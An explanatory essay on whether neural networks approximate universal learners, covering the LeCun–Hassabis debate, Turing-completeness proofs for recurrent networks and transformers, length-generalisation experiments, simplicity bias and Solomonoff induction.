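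In 2025 BabyLM added a simple form of interaction, with a track in which models could learn from a larger model's feedback. The winning model wrote endings for stories, and the larger model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. The winning model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while the best text-only baseline averaged 63.0. Choshen and colleagues merged this track into the others for 2026, partly because no entry had beaten the models in the strict track. They also merged the track for learning from pictures, after its entries failed to beat the baselines. A program that scores stories is a poor substitute for a parent who points at things and responds to what a child wants, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of a real upbringing.

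### Structure or schooling

How much a designer must build in depends on how much education the machine will get. A network that reads trillions of words can become fluent without any built-in grammar or list of facts about objects. The networks people have tried training on 50 million words had too little built in, or the wrong things.

The evidence doesn't yet identify what is missing. It could be knowledge of objects or language, or it could be a more efficient general way of learning, which would fit Turing's hope for a simple child machine. If a network with nothing built in specifically for language matched adults after hearing 50 million words once, that would be strong evidence for the second possibility.

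## Are today's neural networks approximate universal learners?

Today's neural networks can carry out any computation if they have enough memory, but that doesn't make them universal learners. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this in December 2025. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only think they are general. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

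In his reply, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said he thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the data it is learning. But he argued that, in theory, a general architecture can learn "anything computable" given enough time, memory and data. He described the human brain and AI foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of data) as approximate Turing machines.

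LeCun's main example was chess. He said people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was amazing people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and three colleagues responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people are universal in Legg and Hutter's sense, which requires acting well in every computable environment, and that people can adapt to any computable task. They write that even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They want researchers to aim instead for systems that quickly learn to outdo people at anything important.

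Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't learn infinitely many tasks, because the energy for each task would approach zero. That is true if every task gets an equal share. Levin's universal search avoids the problem by giving longer programs smaller shares. But most of those shares are far too small to be useful, so the argument still matters for anyone who wants a practical learner.

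LeCun gave another argument in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He said that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, so no system can solve every problem. For example, a system can learn a patternless table of a million answers only by seeing nearly all of them. But the table is finite and therefore computable, and Hassabis had allowed for "enough" data.

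LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about the word "general" than about machines. LeCun told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

If Hassabis meant that one fixed system can learn to predict every computable sequence, his own premise implies that he is wrong. A network whose training and predictions a Turing machine can carry out is a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that the network never learns to predict, however much time, memory and data it gets. The weaker claim that a universal machine can produce any computable behaviour, given the right program, is true. Some computable learner can also learn every computable classifier from independent samples,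 if the number of samples may depend on the classifier. Neither fact shows that a network trained by gradient descent will learn every computable behaviour or classifier.

### What a network can represent

According to well-known theorems, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. People often cite these theorems to explain why networks work so well. Ebtekar and colleagues call this misleading, because a histogram can approximate the same functions just by dividing the inputs into small boxes and storing an average for each one. A network of this kind also does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size, whereas a Turing machine can keep computing for as long as the problem requires.

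A recurrent network can keep going too, because the values of its units at one step feed into the next. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can imitate any Turing machine. Their universal network had 886 units. It stores a whole stack of bits in the value q of one unit, by writing q in base 4 with the digit 1 for each 0 in the stack and the digit 3 for each 1. The stack 1, 0, 1, with its top written first, becomes

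q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

Each unit replaces negative totals with 0 and totals above 1 with 1. A unit that calculates 4q − 2 therefore outputs the top bit, because the total is at least 1 if that bit is 1 and at most 0 if the bit is 0. Here the total is 1.4375, so the unit outputs 1. To remove the top bit b, the network calculates 4q − 2b − 1, which gives 7/16, the code for the remaining stack 0, 1. Two such stacks make a tape, one for the squares to the left of the machine's position and one for the rest.

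This works only if the network can store fractions of any length exactly. Each bit on the tape takes two bits of precision, so an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number, with its 53 significant bits, can hold only 26 bits of tape. With fixed precision, the network has finitely many states and is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

Large language models use another design, the transformer. It passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, in which each position can gather information from earlier ones, and then produces the next token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that this rules out, for example, tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can do more,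 because it can read back what it has written, as a Turing machine does with its tape.

Researchers have gradually reduced the precision this requires:

| Network | Where it stores the tape | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (Siegelmann and Sontag) | Values of a few units | Grows in proportion to the tape |
| Transformer (Pérez and colleagues, 2019) | Text it has written | Unlimited |
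| Transformer (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) | Text it has written | Grows with the logarithm of the text's length |
| Transformer (Li and Wang, 2025) | A window of recent text | Fixed |

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that the number of intermediate steps determines what a transformer can compute. If that number can grow polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

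Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that one transformer of fixed size and precision can imitate a given Turing machine on inputs of any length, if its context window (the text it can take in at once) is long enough. Their transformer imitates a machine that uses a queue instead of a tape, taking symbols from the front and adding new ones at the back. A sliding window works in much the same way, since each new token pushes out the oldest. The method is slow because the machine can reach a symbol in the middle of the queue only after moving all the symbols in front of it to the back.

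A real model has a window of limited length, so it is a Turing machine only in the sense that a laptop is one. In 2024 Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed that a trained model, and not just a network that exists only in a proof, can be a Turing machine in this sense. They wrote a prompt containing 2,027 simple rules that define a universal machine, and checked that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied each one correctly. With a loop that keeps feeding its output back to it, the model could in principle run any program.

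That is good evidence for Hassabis's premise that foundation models are approximate Turing machines. But the model was following rules that Schuurmans and colleagues had written. In Turing's terms, this shows discipline but not the initiative a learner needs to find the program for itself.

### What training finds

In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested what networks learn without being given the rules. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks patterns by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. The lowest level needs only a fixed number of states, the next needs a stack, and a higher one needs a tape about as long as the input. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500.

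Many networks fitted the training strings perfectly but failed on longer ones. Ordinary recurrent networks generally handled tasks that need only a fixed number of states. On tasks that need a stack or a tape, networks generally succeeded only if their designers had attached one. Transformers did little better than chance on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, though a two-state automaton can do this. More data and longer training didn't help.

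David Chiang and Peter Cholak had already built a transformer by hand that computes parity for strings of any length, so the failure on parity was a failure of training. On strings of up to 40 symbols, the rule "say whether the number of 1s is odd" gives the same answers as "do that up to 40 symbols, then always say no". The first rule is shorter in most programming languages, but a transformer's inductive bias evidently doesn't favor the shorter program in this case.

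Xinting Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which rules a transformer will extend to strings longer than those it was trained on. They proposed that it will extend a rule if a single program in a restricted language, based mainly on counting and comparing, can express that rule for strings of every length. Copying a string without repeated symbols meets this condition, while parity and copying a string with many repeats do not. Their experiments agreed with these predictions.

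Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li (2025) worked out how long the training examples must be for an ideal learner that always chooses the simplest hypothesis that fits. If the true rule is an automaton with n states, the learner needs only the strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols, because any two n-state automata that differ on some string must differ on one of these. For parity, n is 2, so strings of at most two symbols, including the empty string, are enough, whereas the transformers had trained on strings twenty times as long.

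For programs in general, nobody can calculate how long the examples must be. For any program P, one possible rule is "answer yes if the input is longer than the number of steps P takes to finish". If P runs for a billion steps, this rule gives the same answer as "always answer no" on every input of up to a billion symbols. If we could calculate how long the examples had to be to separate such rules, we could solve the halting problem. So even an ideal learner may have no way to tell that its examples are long enough.

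Networks do better when they can write down intermediate steps. For parity, a model can keep a running record of whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so each step depends only on the last entry and the next symbol. In 2024 Kaiying Hou and colleagues trained transformers to write their work as a series of small edits to a text, much as a Turing machine edits its tape. The transformers could then add and multiply longer numbers than those in their training data. But the researchers had to supply the right steps, just as Turing had to work out his machine's table before he could teach it.

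A transformer trained by Nayoung Lee and colleagues (2025) needed less help. They trained it on addition, had it answer slightly longer problems, removed answers that looked unreliable, and trained it on the rest. Repeating this took the transformer from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. The researchers still chose the order of the problems, but the transformer produced the answers used in its later training.

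### Training on random programs

If ordinary training gives networks the wrong bias for some patterns, different training might give them a better one. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated sequences by running random programs on a universal machine, with limits on the programs' length and running time, and trained networks to predict each next symbol. Larger networks came closer to the ideal, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

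Random programs are used as training sources because the ideal predictor for their output, if the programs have no limits, is Solomonoff's mixture. Suppose that a trainer repeatedly picks a source at random, with probability equal to its weight, and has it produce a sequence. The predictor with the lowest average loss over these sequences is the weighted mixture of the sources. For example, a network trained perfectly on the earlier mixture of an alternating source, a source of 0s and a fair coin will, after reading 01, give a probability of 5/6 that the next symbol is 0, as the mixture does. The network's own weights are fixed after training, so it learns about the new sequence only as it reads.

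A real network only comes near the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this matters. Suppose the network's average total loss is at most η bits more than the mixture's. On a source with weight w, the ideal mixture's squared errors add up to at most about 0.69 log₂(1/w). For the network, the limit is about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The second term is small for common sources and enormous for rare ones. These are the limits when η is only 0.01 bits:

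| Weight of the source | Ideal mixture | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about 1 in 1,000) | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) | 13.9 | 11,500 |
| 2⁻³⁰ (about 1 in a billion) | 20.8 | 12 million |

In general, this guarantee can be improved by at most a constant factor. Suppose the mixture gives an opening string a probability of 2⁻²⁰, and a second predictor copies the mixture except on the 10,485 bits after that opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The second predictor loses at most one extra bit on each of these, and the opening occurs in only about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture, so its average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. But if a source always starts with this opening and then follows an exact rule, the predictor gets all 10,485 of these poor predictions, and each adds one half to the total squared error. Li and Teng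 prove that errors on this scale are possible for infinitely many computable sources.

If test sources come up as often as they did in training, the network's average extra error is at most a small multiple of η. A model can therefore do very well on a broad set of tests and still fail on a rare source with a simple rule. LeCun told Manyika about a similar failure, in which a system had seemed "amazingly smart" but "suddenly looks totally stupid" when asked a question from outside its training.

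The theory also suggests a remedy. If no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the total error grows only in proportion to log C + Cη. Designers can keep C small for rare but important tasks by adding more examples of them, including artificial ones, but this helps only with tasks they have thought of.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out a limit to this approach. A network sees finitely many training sequences, and the no-free-lunch argument applies even if those sequences come from Solomonoff's mixture. The network could fit all of them and behave in any way on the others. Since such networks do well on new sequences, this must be partly because of a bias they had before training.

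### A bias towards simple functions

Chris Mingard and colleagues measured such a bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They chose the weights of an untrained network at random and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. A yes-or-no function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

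Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Sterkenburg explains that the probability of a function f roughly followed 2^−K̃(f), where K̃ is an estimate of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method related to the one in zip files. The result hardly depended on the distribution from which Mingard and colleagues drew the weights, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

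The rate of this decline matters because the number of functions of complexity k grows roughly as 2ᵏ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Choosing functions uniformly would instead give nearly all the probability to patternless ones.

Mingard and colleagues also found that this starting bias, combined with the data, predicted fairly well which functions trained networks would compute. They weakened the bias by using a different type of unit and very large starting weights. The altered networks still fitted their training data but generalised worse when the target was simple. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers changed the bias and saw the effect on learning.

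Ebtekar and colleagues give two possible explanations for biases of this kind. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible weights compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Drawing random weights until a wide network fits the data is therefore likely to produce one of these simpler functions. In experiments, networks found this way generalise well. Arthur Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, but nobody knows yet whether ordinary training keeps that measure small.

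Small circuits and narrow networks are not the same as short programs. A short program can contain a loop that runs a million times, whereas a circuit without loops needs separate parts for each round. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs. The parity experiments are evidence that it does not in transformers that answer immediately.

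### Does everything count as an approximation?

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) make the bolder claim to have proved that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's weights and that the model's predictions approximate his method. Their proof uses the fact that any predictor can compress text. The better it predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store the text so that the same predictor can recover it.

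Wan and Mei treat this compressed text as part of a program. The rest of the program is the number of decoding steps and a random seed, which the model uses to continue the text. For each text x, they add up 2⁻ˡ over all such programs, where l is a program's length, to get M̄(x). This sum can't exceed Solomonoff's M(x), because M(x) includes these programs and all the others. As the model's loss falls, the compressed text gets shorter, so M̄(x) rises. They then calculate that predictions based on M̄ are nearly the same as the model's own, apart from a factor that cancels out.

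The weak point is the step from M̄ to M, because M̄ can be below M and rising without getting close to it. The calculation isn't specific to language models, so we can replace the model with Laplace's rule, which predicts from the counts of 0s and 1s. The rule can also compress text, and the same steps lead to the conclusion that it approximates Solomonoff induction. But on 010101..., Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of about one half forever, while the probability from Solomonoff's mixture approaches 1.

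The proof also builds the model's weights into the universal machine, so that they don't count towards the length of any program. Sterkenburg's objection uses a similar construction. For any computable predictor, however bad, we can design a universal machine that runs it first and all other programs later. If we stop the machine early enough, it will have run only that predictor, which therefore counts as a time-limited approximation of Solomonoff induction on that machine. Sterkenburg concludes that it is empty to describe machine learning as getting closer to Solomonoff induction, because the description would fit whatever methods people had developed.

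A user can often improve a model's answers by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Wan and Mei recommend choosing examples where the model gives the correct answer a low probability. In their experiments on sorting messages and news stories, this worked better than choosing examples where that probability was high, especially for smaller models. The result may be useful, but one doesn't need Solomonoff's theory to expect a learner to gain more from examples it finds difficult.

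The claim that neural networks approximate a universal learner has content if someone fixes the measure of simplicity before looking at the network. Mingard and colleagues did this by using a standard compression method, and their networks could have failed the test. Sterkenburg accepts that the result is interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating that method as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. He thinks the finding identifies one particular bias, and that researchers should then ask which kinds of data it suits.

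Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity has to be defined relative to something, and they judge real systems against M^q, the mixture that favours whatever a learner can easily reach. For a trained model, that may include its training data or weights. They say there is only preliminary evidence that real systems roughly approximate M^q. Nobody can calculate M^q, so researchers can only compare a network with other predictors they can run.

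Ebtekar and colleagues cite one such comparison, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), by Delétang and colleagues. Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed small pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, an image format, compressed the same photographic data to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the savings. Even so, the results show that a network can pick up patterns from a few thousand bytes of a kind of data that was almost absent from its training. An ordinary text compressor would do much worse, so Sterkenburg's objection doesn't make this result empty.

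### What recent proofs show about universality

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Earlier that month, a system running another Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, also with a certificate from Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

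A blind search through all possible proofs could in principle find one without any learning, but it would take far too long. The systems that found these proofs must therefore have had a very strong bias towards useful steps. Much of that bias came from training, and it worked on problems nobody had solved before.

This is hard to reconcile with a narrow view of what networks can learn. LeCun told Manyika that a pure language model does no search and that most interesting search problems are intractable. But today's systems combine language models with search and automatic checking, and an intractable class of problems can contain many that a good search method can solve.

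The proofs are much weaker evidence of universality. People choose which conjectures to work on, and the ones they find interesting are a tiny and unusual selection of all mathematical statements. The same systems also write software and answer questions about law and medicine, but people have written a great deal about these subjects too. If modern cryptography is secure, none of these systems can learn to predict a pseudorandom function from examples, even though a short program computes it.

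In mathematics, a system can also try thousands of arguments and keep one that the proof checker Lean accepts. That proof is correct no matter how unreliable the system is. A forecast about new data has no such checker, so we can't infer from a system's success in finding proofs how often its forecasts will be right.
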